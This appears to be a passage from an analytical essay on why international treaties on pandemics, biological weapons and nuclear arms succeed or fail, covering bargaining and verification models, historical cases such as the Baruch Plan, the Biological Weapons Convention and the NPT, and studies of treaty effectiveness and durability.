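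In principle the bargain could enforce itself as the ozone treaty does, because companies would get samples only if they promised vaccines. Genetic data make this difficult, because a company that can download a sequence from an open database may not need the sample. Technical questions about databases are therefore partly about who can free-ride. Negotiators in September had not agreed which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to set up its advisory group, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries.

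Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The November round also ended without a finished annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the World Health Assembly of May 2027. The agreement can't open for signature before then, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reports that rich and developing countries still disagree about how the PABS system would work in practice. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so much of the world's vaccine production could remain outside the system even if other countries reach a deal.

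## Why do rival powers so rarely agree to limit dangerous weapons?

A great power that gives up its weapons risks being threatened or attacked by a rival that keeps them. This risk is a greater obstacle to agreement than free-riding, which is more of a problem among the nearly 200 countries that have to share pathogens and vaccines. The United States and Russia own close to nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and Olson expected groups this small to cooperate fairly easily.

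Rivals have a strong financial reason to agree to limit weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output. Two rivals that arm at the same pace end up with a balance of power they could have had for much less money.

### Agreeing on terms

In the 1980s, political scientists mostly treated arms control as an enforcement problem. Each side would like to cheat but holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. Two states might leave each other's spy satellites alone, for example, because each could shoot down the other's. Such threats work only if both governments expect to keep dealing with each other and care about the years ahead, a condition known as a long shadow of the future.

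Fearon (1998) accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but points out that states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. A missile treaty could require equal totals or equal percentage cuts, and it could count launchers or warheads. Each version favours one side. Both sides may prefer any of them to an arms race and still hold out for the one they like best. They can also bluff, because neither knows the least the other would accept.

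Expecting a deal to last makes it easier to enforce, but it also makes states bargain harder. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two possible treaties. Each is worth 6 a year to the side it favours and 4 a year to the other side, and having no treaty is worth nothing. The treaty will matter for *T* more years. A state that accepts the worse treaty now gets 4*T*. If it holds out for a year and then settles, it gets 6(*T* − 1) if its rival has given in and 4(*T* − 1) if not. Holding out pays if the chance that the rival gives in is greater than

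2/(T − 1).

If *T* is 3, holding out is never worthwhile. If *T* is 5, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%, but if *T* is 21, the chance only has to be above 10%.

Fearon argues that this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than enforcement problems alone. Short treaties may therefore be useful. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on missile launchers that was to run for only five years. This meant that neither side had to live with bad terms for long, but they soon had to bargain again.

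### When cheating could be decisive

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later. The problem is worst for weapons that could give a cheater a decisive lead, because the victim might then be unable to retaliate. Two governments could both want a ban and still reject it, since neither can prove that it, or its successor, will still comply in ten years.

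Complete disarmament is harder to agree on than partial disarmament. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically advanced state that might accept either a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons or a complete ban. A few hidden warheads would change little under the limit but a great deal under a ban, so a ban needs much closer checking.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) blames the rivals' aims instead. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that aims would not matter if monitoring were good enough, because each side would detect cheating at once and could respond. The superpowers signed several treaties during the Cold War while their aims were still opposed, which gives this argument some support.

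### What inspectors might see

If monitoring solves the problem, governments should simply open their bases and laboratories to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why they usually don't is that inspectors may learn too much. In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, τ the chance that monitoring detects work that has not yet succeeded, *k* the cost of the work, *G* what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being caught, and *S* what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. If we ignore the discounting of later periods, a deal can deter cheating only if

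[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20, monitoring has to detect cheating at least 22% of the time when *G* is 70, and at least 67% of the time when *G* is 150.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to detect cheating. If they aren't, the state has to let in inspectors, who may find out where its forces are, how to attack them or how weak they are. The inspecting state might then do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to reveal cheating but low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no military side effects, the two states could always find such a level, however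 tempting it was to cheat.

That proof assumes that a cheater can make only modest progress before the other side has a chance to notice. This is more realistic for battleships, which take years to build, than for pathogens, which a small laboratory can grow in days.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations from three periods:

| Weapons | Could a rival check from outside? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
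|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, through spies and newspapers | No inspections needed | Washington and London naval treaties |
| Armies and aircraft, 1920s and 1930s | No, because states could quickly convert civilian factories and call up conscripts | Yes | No agreement |
| Nuclear missiles, 1964 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | No inspections needed | SALT I |
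| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers were mobile | Yes | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Not many, after a redesign | INF Treaty |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | Yes | No agreement, then war |

The secrets were sometimes embarrassing. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it.

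Better technology may have helped make the INF Treaty of 1987 possible. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked much the same from outside. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the details of the permitted missile. But it is hard to say how much the sensor mattered, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

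Iraq shows how easily governments can misread a refusal to cooperate with inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to that office because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so the access that could show Iraq had disarmed could also expose him to attack. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war. That is too confident, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons as well.

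A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying could in principle avoid the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be honest and to keep out spies. The Iraqi case shows why such trust is difficult.

### How rare is arms control?

Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare, but they do not count agreements. Instead, they use a dataset of national military capabilities to measure the size of the arms races in their three settings, and find that these account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. This shows that the cases are important, but it does not show that the inspection problem caused all that spending, or how often rivals reach agreement.

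In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. That makes arms control slightly more common than war between states. Her definition includes demilitarized zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so a strict count of voluntary limits between rivals would be lower. Neither count shows how often rivals could have agreed but didn't, so "rare" remains a judgement, though a reasonable one given how many rivals and kinds of weapon there have been.

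An older explanation is that domestic hawks block treaties that would benefit their country. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks object mainly because the monitoring is too weak to satisfy them, and that it is weak because stronger monitoring would be unsafe. This probably explains some opposition, but hawks can also oppose a treaty because they want the weapons. Vaynman argues that political upheaval can even help rivals reach a deal. If a government is sure that its rival will cheat, it won't bother to negotiate. Signs of change in the rival's politics make it less sure, and it may then risk a deal with strong monitoring. She thinks this happened with the INF Treaty.

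### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect everything else. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had, but only once the system was working.

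The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order a few days later. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet government objected that the authority would interfere in its economy and that America's friends would hold a majority on it. It also refused to give up the veto, its main protection in a UN where it was usually outvoted. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

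The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could know whether anyone else was building them. Inspection was also unsafe in Coe and Vaynman's sense. Western governments knew little about the Soviet Union, which was a closed country, and inspectors would have learned the locations of industries that American bombers might one day attack.

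Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may well have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. The clause on the veto made it easy for him to refuse, so we can't tell from the negotiations whether he would have accepted inspections.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected state may have a veto.

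Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that a treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention is very unlikely. Biological weapons are small and quick to make, and the equipment closely resembles what vaccine makers use, so spies and satellites reveal little and inspections have to be very intrusive. The most likely explanation for the treaty is that the United States thought it was giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the country did not need them to deter an attack because it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Cheating therefore seemed unlikely to change the balance of power.

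The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, cheated on an enormous scale. Within about two years of signing, it had begun expanding its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention gave neither side a way to check. When an anthrax release in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992.

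Governments spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a system of declarations and inspections. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States had already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own work on biological defence. The United States thought inspections were too dangerous even though it believed it was complying and knew its rival had cheated.

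In 2023 a working group began discussing how to strengthen the convention, and it hoped to finish by the end of 2025. It missed that date, partly because any member can block a proposal. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software that finds suspicious patterns in trade or research records could make outside monitoring more useful, but it can't monitor work inside a closed laboratory.

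The 2026 talks have covered more modest steps as well as verification. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held discussions on scientific advice and practical tools. Governments can use scientific advice to identify worrying developments, but not to find out who is cheating. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats from AI and threats to agriculture and equipment. A wider scope may be sensible, but it also gives governments more to disagree about. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the convention faces a "defining test" of whether prevention can keep pace with biology.

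The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons under a separate mechanism. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of the mechanism's procedures, which date from 1990. A review could update the mechanism, but it could also let governments that fear an investigation weaken it. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have exposed Biopreparat.

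### Why humanity's survival seldom comes first

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought the problem began earlier, with what governments consider a security threat. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy aimed at the survival of humanity rather than of any one nation. In his dissertation, summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he asked why states fail to take extraordinary action against threats to everyone. Securitization means persuading people that something threatens their survival and justifies such action. Sears studied macrosecuritization, where the threat is to humanity as a whole.

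Sears compared three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He argued that no world body can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Agreement is possible when their leaders see the danger mainly as a threat to humanity, but leaders who see it mainly in terms of national security fear their rivals more than the shared danger and try to get ahead. He thought which view wins depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which groups have influence at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

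Of the three cases, only biological weapons led to a treaty. That fits the theory, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of three causes. The United States also thought biological weapons had little military value at the time, so concern for humanity and national interest both favored a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed despite a great deal of talk about humanity, including Baruch's opening statement to the delegates that they were choosing between life and death. Leaders who sincerely put human survival first would still have had to decide who should disarm first and who should inspect whom.

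Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation, based on nuclear weapons and climate change. They argue that warnings of extinction imply humanity's time may be limited, but policymakers tend to act as if it were unlimited. This could explain slow action on climate change, but it explains less about the nuclear arms race, in which governments acted very fast against each other.

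Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is closer to Sears and argues that the strategic culture of rival powers justifies nuclear deterrence and hides the alternative. Lewis-Jones wants great powers to repair their relations and seek security together, and points out that a policy that ends in catastrophe also fails to protect the nation. Most governments would accept that last point but disagree about whether giving up deterrence would make catastrophe less likely.

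Success would also carry a risk. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The strongest states would probably carry out any extraordinary measures taken in humanity's name, and could use them for their own ends.

### Do institutions change interests or reflect them?

The realist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. In his view, great powers write rules that suit them and ignore those that don't, so the rules have little independent effect on war and peace. He also stressed relative gains: a state may reject a deal that would benefit it if its rival would gain more and could turn the difference into military strength. Cameron gives realists some support in *What History Can Teach*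 (2020), arguing that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, replied with Lisa Martin in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests. But they argued that, even when a government's interests stay the same, its willingness to cooperate may depend on whether it can see what its rival is doing, and institutions can supply that information. Institutions can also reveal how much each side is gaining, which makes worries about relative gains easier to settle. They added that governments were unlikely to put so much effort into institutions that made no difference.

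Keohane argues only that institutions can change which actions serve a government's interests, even if its ultimate goals stay the same. Constructivists think that rules can also change those goals. The Soviet Union's secrecy about its biological weapons is weak evidence that the ban had some force, although secrecy also avoided provoking the Americans into restarting their own programme.

Mearsheimer and Keohane can both explain the main cases. Mearsheimer can cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that a great power will ignore a rule it dislikes, while Keohane can attribute the convention's failure to its lack of any means of providing information. The INF Treaty fits Keohane's theory better, because neither superpower would have accepted the limits without inspections, but a realist can argue that Soviet interests had changed first. High compliance does not settle the argument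 either, because governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already mean to do. Showing that a treaty itself changed behavior would require comparing its members with similar states that did not join.

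## Do treaties change what states do?

States that join a treaty usually differ from those that stay out, because governments choose which treaties to join. Mongolia, for example, belongs to the International Whaling Commission and has never broken its ban on commercial whaling, but it has no coast, so we can't use its compliance to judge whether the ban works.

Political scientists call this the selection problem. Suppose 70 countries have little interest in a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of building it. The other 30 are tempted, and each has a 20% chance. A treaty then bans the weapon but changes nobody's plans. Most of the uninterested countries join, since they lose nothing by joining, and most of the tempted ones stay out.

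| | Uninterested countries | Tempted countries | Expected share that build the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 65 | 5 | 2.4% |
| Non-members | 5 | 25 | 16.8% |

Non-members are about seven times as likely as members to build the weapon because of which states chose to join, even though the treaty had no effect. This kind of selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful. A government that tortures prisoners may sign a convention against torture to improve its reputation, and countries may join an environmental treaty just as their pollution is getting worse.

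### What high compliance proves

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their treaties. They reasoned that governments don't usually accept terms that go against their interests, that following a rule takes less effort than deciding each time whether to comply, and that officials feel they ought to keep promises. They thought states usually fall short because the wording is unclear, because countries lack money or skilled staff, or because deadlines arrive before a country can change its industry. They recommended reporting, technical help and patient discussion, and thought sanctions were rarely worth the trouble.

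George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that this was because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They focused instead on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. For example, a treaty that required each country to cut its pollution from 100 units to 98 would produce an average cut of 2 units if every member obeyed. A treaty that required a cut to 50 would produce an average cut of 30 units even if only 60% of members obeyed and the rest did nothing. Downs and his colleagues added that deep treaties need enforcement, because states gain more by cheating on them.

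Each side can explain cases that the other can't. A poor country that files its disease reports late probably lacks staff, and punishing it would be pointless. But a lack of capacity does not explain why the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme. A treaty's depth is hard to judge because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so it is easy to call a treaty shallow simply because states keep it.

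A dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows why that missing comparison matters. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries restricted foreign payments less often once they had accepted an IMF rule against doing so. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the IMF encouraged countries to accept the rule when they had already dropped their restrictions, so the countries that accepted it were mostly ones that already complied. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries that had accepted the rule with countries that had not but had looked similar beforehand. They still found a substantial effect, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials for political scientists. This makes a real effect more likely, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure.

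### Combining 224 studies

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, giving 199 estimates for 53 treaties. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade or finance.

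The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade. To compare them, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect / standard error.

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, then Z, the estimate divided by its standard error, is 2. That is just enough for most researchers to call the effect statistically significant.

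Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The other five groups had no significant effect on average. Some of the largest social benefits came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

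Hoffman and colleagues compared the effects of treaty procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement made a detectable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. This may be because trade partners can retaliate by themselves, or because exporters who profit from a trade treaty lobby their governments to keep it.

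Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and their effects appeared early. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman reports much smaller effects for ratification than for signing, and none for entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work more by changing attitudes during negotiations than by binding states afterwards. But governments may also sign because they have already begun to change their policies, which would produce the same pattern.

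### How far to trust the result

Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, which seems generous given how hard selection bias is to remove. The enforcement finding also has a selection problem. Governments are more willing to accept penalties in treaties they expect to keep, so treaties with penalties might do better even if the penalties deterred no one.

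Another weakness is the use of Z-statistics, which measure how clearly a study detected an effect and can be large even when the effect is small. If a study finds a 4% cut in emissions with a standard error of 2%, its Z is 2. A study with four times as much data that finds the same cut has a standard error of about 1% and a Z of about 4. Trade economists can compare thousands of pairs of countries, so they can detect effects that researchers with a few dozen ratifications would miss. The project's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), was to use standard deviations, which would have been a better measure of size.

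Later studies can also find an effect where earlier ones found none. The first statistical study of whether the World Trade Organization increased trade found no significant effect. Researchers have since produced at least 2,547 estimates in 71 papers, and the average effect is clearly positive, although the estimates vary a good deal with how each study was done.

The human rights results may change as well. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors such as Amnesty International had become stricter over time, so steady ratings hid real improvement. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better records than those that had not, whereas earlier studies had found worse ones. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is particularly hard to assess because nearly every country ratified it within a few years, leaving almost no countries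 for comparison.

For existential risk, the synthesis's most serious limitation is that it includes almost no evidence on arms control. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which rules out SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START. The 2016 plan also required studies to measure something related to health or its social causes. That includes armed conflict, but a study of how many missiles two countries kept would probably not qualify. Secret weapons programmes, such as the Soviet one, leave no reliable yearly figures to analyse. The finding that security treaties had no measurable effect therefore does not establish whether arms control works, and Poirier and Hoffman go too far when they say that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

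### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a more relevant test. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which the five recognized nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members without nuclear weapons must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites.

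In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. However, North Korea secretly produced plutonium while it was a member.

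Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. Some states joined only after they had decided to give up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart before joining in 1991. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions around 1990 but joined only in 1995 and 1998. Iraq and Libya joined early and ran secret weapons programmes anyway.

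Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their design builds on a method outlined in PoliSciData's *Treaty Preferences Reveal True Impact of International Agreements?*. The method treats joining a treaty like voting in a parliament and places countries that join the same treaties close together on a scale. A country's position on that scale is used to estimate how likely it was to join the NPT, whether or not it did. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that, among countries about equally likely to join, those that had ratified the NPT were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

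This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members with non-members, because a general willingness to sign treaties can't explain it. But a government's other treaties reveal little about whether it wants a bomb. South Africa's record on fishing or human rights treaties, for example, would not have shown its sudden change of mind about nuclear weapons. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the estimate. And almost every country has been a member since the late 1990s, which leaves hardly any recent comparisons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached varied results, and considers whether statistics can answer the question at all.

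Comparing members with non-members can also miss part of the treaty's effect. If Japan goes without nuclear weapons partly because South Korea does, the treaty restrains Japan through South Korea's membership as well as its own. The treaty may also restrain non-members by making nuclear technology harder to buy. Its total effect, which is the relevant one for deciding whether the world needs such a treaty, could therefore be larger than the effect of any one country's decision to join.

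### Other reasons for restraint

Even without a treaty, many countries would have had good reasons not to build the bomb. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. In the 1970s the United States also made two other allies, South Korea and Taiwan, give up suspected weapons work by threatening to withdraw support they could not replace. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions had deterred countries from even starting weapons programs. If he is right, the policy looks less effective than it was, because sanctions are imposed only on countries that the threat failed to deter.

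Other countries found nuclear weapons too expensive or too difficult to build. Libya bought centrifuge parts on the black market for years and never got close to a weapon. Military force has also stopped some programmes, as when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

These explanations compete with the treaty only in part. IAEA inspectors can supply the information that sanctions depend on, and other governments can more easily justify sanctions against a country that has broken a promise. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non proliferation treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn credits a combination of export controls, inspections, the threat of sanctions and the norm against proliferation. If he is right, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from pressure by powerful states, much as a law's effect is hard to separate from policing. The NPT most likely made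 a real difference to a fairly small number of countries tempted to build nuclear weapons, with a good deal of help from the United States.

The evidence that the treaty caused disarmament is much weaker. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, but most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow.

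### The treaty in 2026

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last agreed on one in 2010. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators weakened the draft by removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", concerns about North Korea, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February. The draft still stated that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, but that sentence remained in dispute.

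Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a deadlock over Iran, and notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional issue. Jiji Press instead mentions differing views on disarmament. Both may have played a part. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the treaty's members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, all three parts of the original bargain.

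A failed conference is only weak evidence that the treaty is failing. The members' legal obligations stay the same, and one country can block a document that nearly all the others support. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement on a final document.

Iran is a more serious test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1970 and was still a member when the conference met. It denies wanting a bomb, but by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what power stations need and close to weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

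Inspections had given other governments a rough idea of how much uranium Iran had, and they know less now. Other governments could also draw the unwelcome lesson that it is safer to leave the treaty and build nuclear weapons, since North Korea did so and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was. It is unclear whether any government will act on that comparison, because Iran's enrichment was also a reason for the attack.

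### Judging an untested treaty

The average from Hoffman and colleagues is a poor forecast for a new treaty on an existential danger, because many of the treaties behind it concern how governments treat their own citizens, which other states have little reason to police. A strategist would learn more by listing the few states that would be tempted to break the new treaty, then asking what each would do without it and who could penalize violations. Even a treaty with 150 members may achieve nothing if it doesn't change the incentives of those few states.

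The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a treaty to prevent one works. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and a treaty might halve that chance. The chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe is 94% if the treaty is useless and 97% if it works. Someone who starts out thinking the treaty has a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 51% after those 30 years. Stronger evidence will have to come from things inspectors can count, such as closed laboratories and destroyed stockpiles, preferably in countries that had wanted to keep them.

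A treaty can also be worth pursuing when its effect is in doubt. If a danger carries a 1% risk per decade, a treaty with a one-in-five chance of cutting that risk by a quarter reduces it by 0.05 percentage points in expectation. That is half the reduction Shulman and Thornley hope to gain from $400 billion of spending, and negotiations cost far less. But if the treaty also has a one-in-ten chance of raising the risk by a quarter, perhaps because honest members relax their defences while another member cheats, the expected benefit is halved.

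## How long do treaties and international organizations last?

A treaty that halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe does so only while it lasts, and agreements can end in several ways. A member can withdraw, usually by giving notice under a clause in the treaty. The others can carry on without it, unless the treaty had only two parties. A fixed-term treaty can expire, and the members of any treaty can agree to end or replace it. An agreement can also remain legally in force but stop having any effect, as happened with the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany, Japan, the United States and most other countries of the time renounced war.

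Researchers who count these endings get very different results, mostly because they count different things.

### How often members leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with at least three parties) between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5%) had at least one withdrawal. In most five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications since 1945. A state's membership in a given treaty therefore had roughly a 0.2% chance per year of ending in withdrawal.

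Even rare withdrawals can matter for a treaty on dangerous weapons, because it may need every one of a few members. Suppose eight states are indispensable and each has an independent 0.2% chance per year of leaving. The chance that at least one leaves is then about 1.6% per year, and the chance that all eight stay for a century is about 20%.

Many withdrawals also happen when states end a treaty together or move to a new one. For example, a country that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically withdraws from nine older conventions. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010 but classified only 572 as unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. Most of the others were joint endings or moves to a new treaty. States had unilaterally left 222 of the 2,579 treaties in Schmidt's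 data (about 9%), including nine of the 244 security treaties (about 4%). These rates are less reassuring than they look, because neither Schmidt nor Helfer counted exits from bilateral treaties, which include most nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow.

The best count of withdrawals from international organizations is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). It records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four per year across all countries, with no increase in recent years. It includes only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About half of the states that left eventually returned.

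### How often organizations die

Organizations end more often than one would expect from these withdrawal figures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021) builds on her earlier count of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23.

She counts an organization as dead if its members dissolve it, its founding treaty expires, it merges with another organization, a substantially different one replaces it, or it does nothing for ten years. Mergers and replacements account for 101 of the 218 deaths, so only about a fifth of the 561 organizations ended without another body taking over. Large organizations die even less often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815.

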